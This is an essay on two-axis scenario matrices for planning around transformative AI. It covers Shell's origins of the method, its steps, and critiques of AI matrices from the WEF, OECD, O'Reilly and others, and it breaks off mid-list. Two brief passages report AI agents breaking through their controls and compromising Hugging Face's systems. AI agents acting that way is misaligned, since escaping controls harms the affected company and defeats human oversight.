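# How useful are two-axis scenario matrices for planning around transformative AI?

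## What is a scenario matrix, and how is one built?

A scenario matrix is a planning tool for decisions made under conditions nobody can foresee. Planners pick two uncertainties that matter a great deal to the decision and give each one two contrasting outcomes. Each of the four combinations becomes a scenario, a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners use the scenarios to test plans, not to make predictions. The matrix is also called a 2x2, or the scenario-axes technique. The method developed in the oil industry, and governments, companies and AI policy groups now use it to prepare for advanced AI.

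The advanced AI these planners have in mind is often transformative AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on AI risk, defines this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. That is a very high bar. When the foundation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much bigger than the change around the Black Death or the two world wars. Because the definition depends on a system's effects on society, whatever its architecture, *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* treats transformative AI as a milestone to plan around. Other writers use the term more loosely. The Centre for Future Generations found in *Beyond the AI Hype* that some uses include the reorganisation of industries that AI already causes.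 Ordinary forecasting could handle most of what the loose sense covers, so from here on the term means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

People who plan for a change of that size face deep uncertainty, meaning they cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, contrast this with ordinary uncertainty, where people can estimate probabilities from how similar events turned out. There have been perhaps two transitions on the scale of the industrial revolution, and one of them, the spread of farming, happened mostly before anyone kept records. With so few past cases, planners rely on judgement, and their judgements differ. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at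 10% or more, but acknowledged that its view of AI's prospects was very contentious. Nobody has a full list of possible outcomes either, so a plan may succeed or fail because of an event no planner thought of.

### From RAND to four boxes

Scenario planning has military roots. Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research body that advised the US military, and urged people to think through the consequences of nuclear war when most preferred not to. In the 1960s he introduced scenarios to companies, including Royal Dutch/Shell, as Scearce and Fulton (2004) recount in *What If?*, a manual for non-profit organisations.

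Shell's planning system looked six years ahead and assumed that current trends would continue, but its oilfields and refineries took so long to build that six years was too short. The manager Ted Newland arrived in London in 1965 and was told to think about the future, with little indication of what the company wanted from him, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. The economist Pierre Wack joined the work in 1967, the year of Shell's first scenario exercise according to Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021). Wack was then at Shell Française, the group's French company, and he drew Shell's first scenario matrix for France.

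Peter Schwartz later made the four-box version standard. He took the tool from Shell to Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that trained executives in it, and set out the procedure in a bestseller, *The Art of the Long View* (1991). *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) describes the matrix as the default technique since that book, so dominant that most practitioners do not know of the two dozen or so others. One of these, morphological analysis, lists all combinations of several uncertainties and removes the inconsistent ones; the matrix is its smallest case, with two uncertainties and two outcomes each. In scenario discovery, a more recent relative, analysts use computers to test a plan in many simulated futures and define the scenarios by the conditions in which it fails.

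### The steps, with Wack's France as the example

FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a workshop guide adapted from Schwartz's book, has eight steps. Scearce and Fulton group much the same work into five phases. Wack followed neither version. He drew his matrix about twenty years before Schwartz published the method, and no notes survive to show how he chose his two axes. Describing his work in terms of these steps is therefore a reconstruction, but they fit closely enough to show what each step is for, and the places where they don't fit are also instructive.

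Planners start with a decision and a date. Scearce and Fulton advise them to interview the decision-makers and some informed outsiders, then reduce the answers to one focal question. For example, a Californian community college asked whether it should get smaller over the next ten years in order to get stronger. Most organisations look five to ten years ahead, or less where the subject changes quickly. The date has to be far enough away to challenge conventional wisdom but near enough that managers still take the stories seriously. In Wack's case, Shell set the date by asking a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead, in an exercise called Horizon Year Planning. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, states no focal question for France, but it was evidently how to plan an oil business in a country whose rules limited Shell's market share.

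The next step is to list driving forces, meaning changes outside the organisation that could affect the question. Facilitators often work through a checklist (politics, economics, society, technology, the natural environment, law) so that participants don't list only the forces they meet every day. The organisation itself is left off the list. Wright and colleagues explain that in the basic form of the method, the scenarios describe the conditions the organisation will face, not its own actions, and its response is considered later. FoAM also allows local factors when the main problem seems to be local.

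For France, Wack mentions only a few forces. Producers had recently developed natural gas in France and the Netherlands, and gas was the one fuel that could compete with oil. The French state ran an oil regime that favoured national companies, but European Community policy might oblige France to change it.

Planners then separate what is nearly certain from what is not. GBN calls the nearly certain things "predetermined elements", a term from Wack, who illustrated it with the Ganges. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper river, it will predictably have extraordinary effects at Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. Demographic change is the usual example in business. Predetermined elements go into all four scenarios.

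Wack did this step out of order. He began with the uncertainties and learned what was, in his words, "certain and inevitable and what was not" only by studying how they interacted. The wider Horizon Year exercise identified several inevitable changes: the oil market would switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market, spare production capacity would almost disappear, and the world would come to depend on the Middle East to balance supply.

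Planners then rank the remaining forces by their importance to the focal question and their uncertainty. FoAM has participants score each force from one to ten on both, or place it on a diamond-shaped chart whose top corner holds the forces that score high on both. Forces in that corner are called critical uncertainties. Both French forces belong there. The amount of gas would affect how much oil the French burned, and the regime would affect how much of that oil Shell could sell. In the late 1960s, neither was easy to predict.

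Groups then draw two critical uncertainties as axes, each a line between two contrasting outcomes. The axes cross to form four quadrants, one for each combination of outcomes. Scearce and Fulton describe choosing the pair as trial and error, and tell groups to try several pairs until one gives four believable stories that differ from one another and test the strategy. They warn against a set that amounts to a best case, a worst case and a most likely case. A pair can also fail when the outcome on one axis almost determines the outcome on the other. A third axis is possible, but in FoAM's experience participants find the resulting cube hard to keep in mind.

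Wack's axes were the availability of natural gas (large or small) and the French oil regime (unchanged or liberalised). His published diagram shows only the axes. The entries in the table describe what each combination would have meant for Shell.

| | Oil regime stays the same | Oil regime liberalises |
|---|---|---|
| **Much natural gas** | Gas takes customers from oil, and national companies keep their privileged share of what is left | Shell may compete freely, but for a market that gas is eating into |
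| **Little natural gas** | Oil has no serious rival, yet the rules still hold Shell to a small share | Oil has no serious rival and Shell can go after all of the market |

In the sixth step, planners develop each quadrant into a narrative that runs from the present to the chosen date, with a chain of causes that a sceptical colleague could follow. They bring back the forces that were not chosen as axes and work out how each would behave in each scenario. They also name the scenarios. Wack later regretted a set of six drawn up in 1972, partly because none had a name that conveyed what drove it.

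How long the stories should be depends on who will read them. Scearce and Fulton recommend full narratives for a wide audience that took no part in the work, and think short descriptions are enough for a group that only wants to start a strategy discussion. Detail also adds to the workload, which would have almost quadrupled at Shell Française if Wack's team had described each of its four futures as fully as a normal Shell plan. This problem later led Shell to build flexible simulation models and keep specialists on hand who could quickly assess what a given alternative would mean.

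The seventh step is the stress test, in which planners check how a plan would fare in each scenario. Scearce and Fulton have groups imagine living in one scenario at a time and ask what they would do today if they knew it was coming. Some answers recur in all four scenarios. A plan that does acceptably well in all or most of them is a robust strategy, and planners can usually go ahead with it. Answers that work well in only one or two scenarios are bets, and most organisations end up with a mixture of robust strategies and bets.

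Some planners add wildcards here, events they consider unlikely but that would have large effects. For example, a teaching hospital in Oregon rehearsed an eruption of Mount Hood, a volcano quiet since the mid-1800s. The hospital wanted a contingency plan, but it did not build its strategy around an eruption.

Wack was disappointed with the French matrix he had drawn. Each quadrant implied its own strategy, and the strategies were, in his words, "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting". A company would expand if it expected little gas and an open market but hold back if it expected plentiful gas and a closed market, and the matrix did not help it choose. Wack concluded that simply combining obvious uncertainties does little to help with decisions. He called such sets first-generation scenarios, useful for understanding a system and finding out what in it is predetermined, and he thought planners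 had to go through them to reach scenarios that managers could act on. The scenarios that made Shell's name in the 1970s came from that second stage and did not form a 2x2 matrix.

Last, planners choose signposts, which are observable events that suggest which scenario is coming about. GBN calls them leading indicators. A signpost may be obvious, such as the passing of a disputed law, or subtle, such as a slow rise in volunteering. Planners should be able to use each one to decide when to take up an option they had set aside because it suited only one quadrant. Wack lists none for France, but plausible ones include a European ruling against the French regime or a run of new gas finds. Scearce and Fulton admit that organisations short of time sometimes skip this step.

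### What its users claim for it

People who plan with scenarios claim four main benefits. Most of these claims are about scenario planning in general, of which the matrix is the most common form.

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that a small set of contrasting futures helps offset narrow thinking and overconfidence, and lets people see a wider range of opportunities and threats.

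They also maintain that scenarios expose hidden assumptions, especially managers' assumptions about what is plausible. Wack saw this as the whole point of scenarios. He argued that every manager makes decisions using a private mental model of how the world works, and that a study of the future that doesn't change this model runs off "like water on a stone". After his first attempts, he stopped trying to write a good document about the business environment and tried to change how decision-makers saw it.

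The claim most closely tied to the matrix itself is that it helps planners find robust strategies. Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, a short guide to the 2x2, says policymakers use the technique to find out whether a policy's direction holds up across a range of environments. In practice, a robust strategy often includes slack. Wright and colleagues mention contracts with get-out clauses and spare resources for meeting unforeseen demands.

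Finally, scenarios give colleagues a common vocabulary. Shell's planners called the coming disruption of the oil market "the rapids", and Wack reports that by the time it arrived, Shell companies from Finland to New Zealand understood the term and could adapt in their own ways without orders from the centre. Scearce and Fulton describe a similar effect in South Africa in 1991, where a group of politicians, activists, unionists and business leaders wrote four scenarios for the end of apartheid. The scenarios' names, among them Ostrich for a breakdown of negotiations and Icarus for a spending boom that ends in a crash, became part of the public debate.

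Users of scenario matrices are firm that prediction is not one of the method's purposes. Chermack and colleagues describe its benefits as coming "without trying to predict the future". Scearce and Fulton would judge a set of scenarios by whether it helped an organisation to learn and act, even if none of the stories came true. A probabilistic forecast, by contrast, gives a numerical chance that a defined event will happen by a stated date, and someone can later score it. The matrix belongs to a school of scenario planning known as intuitive logics, which attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, whereas the two rival schools that Wright and colleagues describe look for the most probable ones.

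Wack granted that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, because the world often does not change, but he complained that they fail at turning points, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack was still willing to make firm predictions about anything he had classed as predetermined. In 1973 his team told Shell's managers that a sharp rise in the price of oil was coming, and left open only when it would come, how large it would be and how the various players would react.

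## Which scenario matrices are in use for advanced AI?

Several organisations have drawn two-by-two matrices about AI since 2024, most of them about the years to 2030. Some show possible worlds, as Wack's did for France. Others show combinations of policy goals, or groups of people who disagree about AI. Planners can test a plan only against possible worlds, so they should check which kind of matrix they have.

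### Four futures for jobs

The fullest matrix of possible worlds is *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, which the World Economic Forum wrote with the help of chief strategy officers and released on 7 January 2026. It is meant to help leaders "stress-test assumptions" when they decide how their companies should invest in AI and in staff until 2030.

One axis is whether AI gains capability and autonomy exponentially or incrementally. The other is how many workers have the skills for an economy that runs on AI.

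| | AI skills widespread among workers | AI skills limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | Supercharged Progress: productivity soars and many occupations vanish, but workers move into directing teams of AI agents | The Age of Displacement: companies automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment spikes |
| **Incremental AI progress** | Co-Pilot Economy: the AI investment bubble has burst, and most industries use AI to assist workers | Stalled Progress: a few companies and regions keep the gains, and routine jobs disappear |

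Every quadrant has benefits and drawbacks. In Supercharged Progress the world economy grows at nearly double-digit rates, yet wages fall in most sectors and regulators cannot keep up. Stalled Progress brings weak growth and a frustrated public, but the slower pace gives governments time to agree on AI standards before the technology spreads widely. A company therefore cannot plan simply by aiming for the best quadrant. Only the two exponential quadrants come near transformative AI. The Forum calls the technological progress in Stalled Progress "far from transformative", and in the Co-Pilot Economy companies use AI widely but not deeply.

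The Forum also tracks eight indicators, such as unemployment (5% at the start) and the share of businesses scaling up AI agents (23%), and uses arrows to show where each would head in each scenario. Planners could use them to judge which scenario is unfolding, though the indicators for the two axes are weak. The Forum acknowledges that no standard global measure of AI skills exists, so nobody can say with much confidence where the world is on the workforce axis. It measures AI progress by the average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images and text. That average was already 84.2 out of 100, which leaves little room to tell exponential progress from incremental.

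The paper ends with nine strategies that the Forum calls "no-regret", its term for robust, and that it derived from the scenarios and from workshops with strategy officers. Some are too general for any scenario to count against them. For example, it is hard to picture a company regretting that it started small and expanded what worked.

The Forum's more specific advice fits poorly with some of its own scenarios. One strategy is to invest in collaboration between people and AI, and in workflows that AI agents carry out. But in the Age of Displacement, opportunities for people and AI to complement each other are disappearing by 2030. In Stalled Progress, fully agent-run networks take off only at a few leading companies, and overcommitting to AI is one of the top risks. The investment looks more like a bet on the other two quadrants. Some version of it may suit every scenario, since the Forum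 recommends formal oversight roles for people in the Age of Displacement and AI-assisted workflows in Stalled Progress. But these versions are quite different, and a company would need to know which one to fund.

Other organisations use different axes. A companion paper from the World Economic Forum combines technology with geoeconomics, the use of trade and finance in rivalry between states, to produce four scenarios for the world economy in 2030. The Entrepreneurs' Organization, a network of business founders, uses AI capability as one of its two axes. People who work on AI risk have a grid that plots how hard it is to make AI pursue its developers' goals against how soon transformative AI arrives.

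The consultancy Deloitte has a matrix of four scenarios for employers. One axis is whether organisations will treat AI agents primarily as labour, which might mean giving them employee IDs and defined roles, or as infrastructure. Deloitte expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios, and thinks the scenarios are most useful for showing organisations how ready they are.

That expectation makes signposts harder to use, because they work best when events favour one scenario over the rest. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), an article for business leaders in the Wharton School's online magazine, has the same problem. It lays out four trajectories and opens with six months of AI news that often points in very different directions. In one incident, AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

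### The OECD's grid of goals

The OECD drew its matrix in 2024 for its Global Strategy Group, a forum of senior officials from member governments. One axis is safety and responsibility, and the other is inclusion and access. The OECD chose them to reflect the major strands of the global debate on AI policy. The quadrants differ in how much priority the global governance system (roughly, the laws, agreements and institutions that govern AI across borders) gives to each.

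If the system gives priority to both, the result is what the OECD calls the ideal scenario, in which trustworthy AI benefits everybody. In two "suboptimal" scenarios, it pursues one goal at the expense of the other, which would presumably mean either well-controlled AI that few people can use, or AI that everyone can use but that has weak safeguards. In the worst case, it achieves neither. The OECD also discusses two themes in each scenario, one covering sustainable development, productivity, work and social cohesion, and the other covering competitive markets and shifts of power in the world.

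Hardly anyone wants less safety or less inclusion for its own sake, so the axes make one scenario better than the other three before anyone writes them. Wack's axes for France had no such ranking, because plentiful gas was bad for Shell but good for the gas sellers.

A grid like this can still show officials who care mainly about safety what they would lose by neglecting access, and vice versa. The two goals can also conflict. For example, restricting who may download a powerful model makes misuse harder, but it may also shut out researchers in poorer countries. The two suboptimal scenarios are a reasonable starting point for debating how much of one goal to give up for the other.

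### A map of opinions

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses a 2x2 to sort people by their beliefs about AI. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia.

People in the top left expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and attribute it to many heads of AI companies. They also put some of the industry's strongest critics there, because those critics rely mainly on slowing AI down to keep society safe. People in the bottom right treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The bottom left would hold people who take neither the technology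 nor the bottlenecks seriously.

The top right is the "missing" quadrant, for people who take both seriously. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people reason this way, though they do not claim to be the only ones. In their example from medicine, a determinist expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. The opposite camp replies that clinical trials take years, and the conversation often stops there. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next how to make drug testing faster.

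The essay announces a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and uses the chart to explain where STABL stands and why its research agenda is worth pursuing, not to test a plan. Company heads who want to race ahead and critics who want to slow them down fall in the same quadrant, so a person's quadrant does not show which policy they favour.

### Why only possible worlds can test a plan

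A stress test amounts to filling in a table with plans as rows and scenarios as columns. Each cell holds u(a, s), which is how well plan a does in scenario s. This works only if the scenarios differ in ways that affect the result and the planner has little or no influence over which one occurs.

Ingram (2026), in *AI will Transform the Future*, gives insurers enough detail to fill in a row. Ingram, a risk specialist writing for the Society of Actuaries, describes four futures for the next five to ten years. Suppose an insurer plans to adopt AI early and on a large scale:

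- If the economy adjusts smoothly, AI cuts the insurer's costs and a boom lifts its investments.
- If mass lay-offs cause a depression, customers cannot afford cover, claims on the remaining policies surge and the investments collapse, whatever the insurer has saved on staff.
- If the economy muddles through, the insurer struggles to keep people who can maintain its AI, and some of the systems grind to a halt.
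- If AI fails to pay its way, early adopters have to justify an investment whose running costs are rising.

Early adoption clearly succeeds in only one of the four scenarios, so the insurer might decide to adopt AI in stages. Ingram advises companies to plan changes for each scenario, watch for early warning signals, and make the changes when a signal appears.

Officials could not fill in a row like this from the OECD's grid. Suppose governments jointly plan to pay for safety testing and to give poorer countries access to computing power. If they carry out the plan, the world ends up in or near the ideal corner. Asking how the plan would fare in the worst corner, where the system achieves neither goal, is close to asking how it would fare if governments did not carry it out. In the notation above, s depends on a, so the plan determines the column and the other three cells stay empty.

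Whether an axis lies outside the planner's control, however, depends on who is planning. A small country has almost no influence over global governance, so other governments' priorities are as far outside its control as the supply of gas was for Shell. Its ministers could reasonably ask how a national AI strategy would fare if the rest of the world neglected safety, and the OECD's corners would then work as possible worlds. In the Forum's matrix, a single company has little effect on how many workers have AI skills, but governments run schools and pay for retraining, so for an education ministry that axis is partly a result of its own plan.

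A map of opinions fails as a stress test for a different reason. Its quadrants contain people with different views of the same world, and at most one of those views is correct. Placing a plan on the map shows who would support it, which helps in finding allies, but not how the plan would turn out.

They can fix this by supposing that each group is right in turn. For example, a drug regulator might plan to speed up clinical trials. If AI finds many promising drugs and trials remain the bottleneck, the plan helps a great deal. If AI finds few, faster trials still help ordinary drugs. If superintelligence removes every bottleneck, the regulator has wasted some money. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes a similar exercise, which crosses AI capability with speed of adoption to test whether AI is unprecedented or a normal technology.

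### Scenarios without a second axis

Some scenario sets do not use a 2x2 matrix. Ingram's four futures are organised around a main driver, AI's effect on employment, rather than axes. Ingram also calls the muddling-through scenario probably the most likely, a judgement that users of the intuitive-logics method avoid. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, uses morphological analysis to develop five scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) provides a set for British policymakers.

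The OECD also changed its approach. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), a working paper published in February, uses one dimension, how far AI itself progresses, with four outcomes. The paper is meant to give governments a baseline for policy and draws on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it still needs from people |
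|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, but unreliably | Detailed prompts, context and review |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Clearly defined tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month | General direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, in pursuit of broad goals that it can revise | Collaboration where necessary; most robots still lag behind people |

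These scenarios are possible worlds because no single government decides how far AI progresses, and a plan can succeed in one scenario and fail in another. The four steps also give a planner more detail about AI than an axis with two ends. For example, it is unclear where on the Forum's AI axis to place a world in which AI can do a month of digital work with only general direction.

Progress may also be uneven, so Hobbs and colleagues score AI from one to five on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and give each scenario two variants. If progress continues, for instance, AI might be forgetful in one variant and confined to digital work in the other. They assign no probabilities. They think the evidence is too thin to rule out any of the four scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

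Their evidence stops at October 2025, so their scenarios are already becoming outdated. They cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, that length would quadruple by December 2026, and a plateau then would be well above the one in their first scenario, which keeps AI at about its 2025 level.

The single dimension leaves out how society responds. A labour ministry cannot use it to predict how many people will lose their jobs, because that also depends on how fast companies adopt AI and how easily workers move. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use an economic model to estimate growth, wages and unemployment for different paths of AI capability. In their modest scenario, AI adds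 less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed US adults, and the median answers fit the middle scenario, in which GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030. A planner who disagrees with the model's assumed pace of automation can change it and work out a new scenario, which is much harder to do with a written story. But every scenario depends on the same model being roughly right about how an economy absorbs AI.

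## How should the two axes be chosen, and what goes wrong?

Planners can build many different matrices from the same list of uncertainties, and the two they choose as axes determine which futures they spend time on. In the textbook method, both axes should be critical uncertainties, meaning they are important to the decision and hard to predict. They should also be independent of each other and outside the planner's control.

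### Four tests for a pair

An uncertainty matters if the best plan depends on how it turns out. In *Teaching scenario planning*, Wright, Cairns and Goodwin tell groups to ask which uncertainties "would really make a difference" to the organisation. A famous uncertainty can be irrelevant to a particular plan. For example, a care home deciding how many nurses to train has little reason to care which company builds the best AI model, but it may care a lot about how well robots can lift patients.

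The test for uncertainty applies to an event's outcome, not to whether it happens. If the law requires an election within the period, its result can still serve as an axis.

To test whether two axes are independent, Wright, Cairns and Goodwin label the outcomes A1 and A2 on one axis and B1 and B2 on the other, then check whether all four pairings are viable. If one or two are not, they merge the two uncertainties into one and have the group pick another from those it charted as both important and unpredictable. Suppose a union chooses "AI can do most office work" and "employers replace most office staff with AI" as its axes. Employers could hardly do the second without the first, so one quadrant is empty and the union needs a different pair.

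The OECD's grid fails the last test when governments acting together are the planners. In the tongue-in-cheek *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) call this kind of mistake confusing scenarios with strategy. They also warn against building scenarios from the surroundings an organisation can influence, such as its customers and suppliers. They say planners should build them from wider conditions the organisation cannot influence, then use them to see what might happen to those customers and suppliers.

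The tests for importance and independence are hard to satisfy together. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, notes in its matrix instructions that drivers with many links to other drivers often have a high impact. AI capability is an extreme case, because it affects hiring, profits, military power and how worried governments are. A group that picks the two most important uncertainties from its list will often pick two that are linked.

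### O'Reilly's matrix of AI and jobs

Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the publishing company O'Reilly Media, ran into this problem when drawing a matrix of AI and jobs in 2026. He first considered AI capability and speed of adoption, the pair mentioned in the previous section. Capability was clearly advancing quickly. On SWE-Bench, a test of programming tasks, AI solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. But Yale's Budget Lab found no massive shift of US workers between occupations from 2022 to 2025. O'Reilly concluded that deployment was the limiting factor, and merged the two uncertainties into one axis for the scale of AI's impact.

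The second axis is what people mainly use AI for. They can use it for efficiency, as when Jack Dorsey cut 40% of the staff at the payments company Block and said a smaller team could do the same work. Or they can use it to do more, as when Insilico Medicine designed a drug for a lung disease in a fraction of the usual time.

| | Gradual impact | Rapid impact |
|---|---|---|
| **AI used mainly to do more** | The Augmentation Economy: AI makes individual workers more productive and more valuable, and employers use the time saved to improve their services | The Great Transformation: whole new industries appear, but the people who lose jobs are often not the ones who get the new ones |
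| **AI used mainly for efficiency** | The Slow Squeeze: the economy looks normal, with slightly fewer entry-level jobs and slightly more pressure on wages each year | The Displacement Crisis: companies replace staff quickly, unemployment passes 10% and the stock market slumps |

O'Reilly finds evidence for several quadrants at once. Workers with AI skills earned 56% more than others, which fits the Augmentation Economy. Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from its peak, which fits the Slow Squeeze. Block's share price rose 20% after its lay-offs, a sign that investors reward the behaviour that leads to the Displacement Crisis.

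The merged axis combines what AI can do with how widely employers use it, and planners need to know the two separately. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the share of work AI takes over is the share it could do multiplied by the share of employers who let it. AI would take over 20% of the work if it could do 80% and 25% of employers used it, or if it could do 25% and 80% of employers used it. Both worlds are at the same point on O'Reilly's axis. In the first, a change in the law or one aggressive competitor could trigger years of delayed job losses, so a labour ministry should start retraining people now. In the second, wider adoption could replace little more work, and some employers may have cut too deeply and need to rehire. O'Reilly mentions a finding that companies were laying people off because of AI's potential, not its performance. This suggests that cuts went further than AI's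 capability justified, but O'Reilly places it in the Slow Squeeze, where adoption is gradual.

AI capability grows in all four of O'Reilly's scenarios, so they leave out a world in which progress stalls, which is the OECD's first scenario for 2030. This omission may not matter to an investor who only wants to know how much labour AI will replace by a certain date.

UNDP instructs planners to make the ends of each axis clear and specific, but its sample axis for AI adoption runs from "rapid, equitable" to "slow, uneven". The axis leaves out rapid but uneven adoption, which is at least as easy to imagine.

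O'Reilly's second axis may not be an uncertainty at all. In the article's last part, headed "The future is up to us", O'Reilly describes every company that uses AI to do its existing work with fewer people as making a choice for the lower half of the grid. By the standard of Ramirez and colleagues, such a choice is strategy, not an uncertainty. The axis still works for a single company if it stands for what everyone else does. O'Reilly's advice fits this reading, because it says a company that aims for the upper right will do better even if the rest of the world chooses otherwise.

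The evidence for that advice is thin. O'Reilly cites PwC research in which a fifth of companies captured three-quarters of the economic gains from AI, and the leaders concentrated on growth. But companies with money and loyal customers find growth easier to pursue, so a struggling company might not get the same result by copying them. O'Reilly also expects small businesses to struggle in the lower quadrants, because an economy focused on efficiency squeezes their margins, so for them doing more looks like a bet that the future falls in the upper half.

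O'Reilly's article contains the material for a better axis, which is whether demand keeps up as AI raises output. The article draws on a draft paper by the economists Garicano, Li and Wu, in which AI replaces workers in a job only once demand for what they produce stops keeping up with output. Until then, companies can use the extra productivity to sell more. The economist Alex Imas considers the amount of unmet demand, job by job, one of the big questions of our time. No company decides whether demand will keep up, and nobody knows whether it will, so this axis passes two tests that "what do we use AI for?" fails. But it is tied to the first axis, because the faster AI raises output, the sooner demand is likely to run out.

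### When the axes move together

Linked axes cause problems even if all four quadrants are possible. In their 2019 review, Wright and colleagues point out that a left-wing or right-wing election victory makes some policies on free health care more likely than others. A hospital could still use the election result and the future of free care as its axes, since governments sometimes adopt unexpected policies, but it would be wrong to treat the four combinations as equally likely.

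Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability has a 50% chance of being high by the planner's date. Adoption is high 80% of the time if capability is high, but only 20% of the time if capability is low.

| | High adoption | Low adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| **Low capability** | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |

High adoption has a 50% chance overall (40% plus 10%), so each axis still looks 50/50 on its own. The matrix doesn't show that two of the quadrants are four times as likely as the other two. A team that divides its time equally among the quadrants would spend half of it on worlds with a combined chance of 20%. The axes would also pass the test for independence, which only requires that each pairing be possible. If the link were stronger, with a 95% chance of high adoption at one end of the other axis and 5% at the opposite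 end, the two mixed quadrants would drop to 2.5% each. The matrix would then be little more than a single scale from "not much AI" to "a lot of AI".

These numbers are also a fair defence of O'Reilly's merged axis, which would still cover 80% of the probability. Whether the remaining 20% matters depends on the plan. High capability with low adoption would lead to pent-up job losses, and a labour ministry might reasonably prepare for a one-in-ten chance of that. Planners in the intuitive-logics school would not assign such probabilities, but leaving them out does not make the quadrants equally likely.

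### Quadrants that may be empty

Some people think one quadrant of the usual AI matrices could never happen. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Michael Dickens (2026) considers only two futures plausible. Either AI progress slows down, because it hits a natural wall or people deliberately stop it, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. On this view, there is no middle world in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming carries on. Dickens was writing for animal advocates, but the argument applies to any matrix that crosses the arrival of transformative AI with how much the rest of society changes.

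Dickens mainly argues against the idea that AI will solve the technical problems of growing meat without animals while regulation still holds the product back. AI good enough to do the science would also be better than people at campaigning and policy, so Dickens sees no reason to expect the political obstacles to remain. Even if AI never surpassed a 99th-percentile human, Dickens expects close to 100% unemployment.

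Commenters on the essay gave reasons why the middle world might exist. Hazo argued that if AI does what people want, there will still be people, and many of them find lab-grown meat unnatural and might keep asking for farmed meat. titotal imagined someone from 1965 learning that immensely powerful computers now fit in a pocket but that no human has travelled beyond the moon. Technologies run into practical limits that are hard to foresee, so one part of life can change enormously while another hardly changes.

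Dickens is right that a scenario has to explain why AI transforms one part of society and leaves another alone. Consumer taste is one such explanation, but it is less believable for something like the job market, where employers have a strong reason to switch to AI. Dickens also expects a transition period, probably short, before AI matches people in general. A quadrant where AI transforms only part of society could describe that transition in a matrix that ends in 2030, but would be much harder to fill in one for 2050. A group can test the quadrant by trying to write out the chain of causes up to its chosen date, and drop it if nobody can.

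If Dickens is right, the two axes merge and planners need a new second one. They might choose whether developers succeed in giving a superintelligent AI human values, but that question arises only if somebody builds one. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, arranges AI futures as a tree, in which each later question arises only after a particular answer to the one before. The first question is whether AI becomes massively better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. If it does not, the next is whether weaker AI still automates almost all jobs. If AI does become that capable, the next is whether its makers have instilled their values in it and, if they have not, how deadly the result is.

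Borretti's tree has six questions, five with two answers and one with three. Combining the answers freely would give 96 futures, but the tree has ten endings. Two of them, a disaster caused by human misuse and a ban on superintelligence, branch off before any of the six questions comes up.

A 2x2 matrix works poorly when the second question matters mainly under one answer to the first. Crossing "superintelligence or not" with "human values or not" gives four quadrants but roughly three different worlds, because the two without superintelligence are hard to tell apart. They differ somewhat, since weaker AI can also misbehave, as the agents that compromised Hugging Face did. But planners would probably write much the same story for both or exaggerate the small difference between them.

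### Sixteen futures in every quadrant

Most lists of uncertainties have many more than two entries. Suppose that a government lists AI capability, adoption, the number of competing AI suppliers, international cooperation, public trust, and the price of electricity, and that each of these six has two possible outcomes.

- The six uncertainties have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible combinations.
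- The government could choose its two axes in 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 ways, which gives 15 different matrices.
- Any one matrix fixes two of the uncertainties and leaves four open, so each quadrant contains 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

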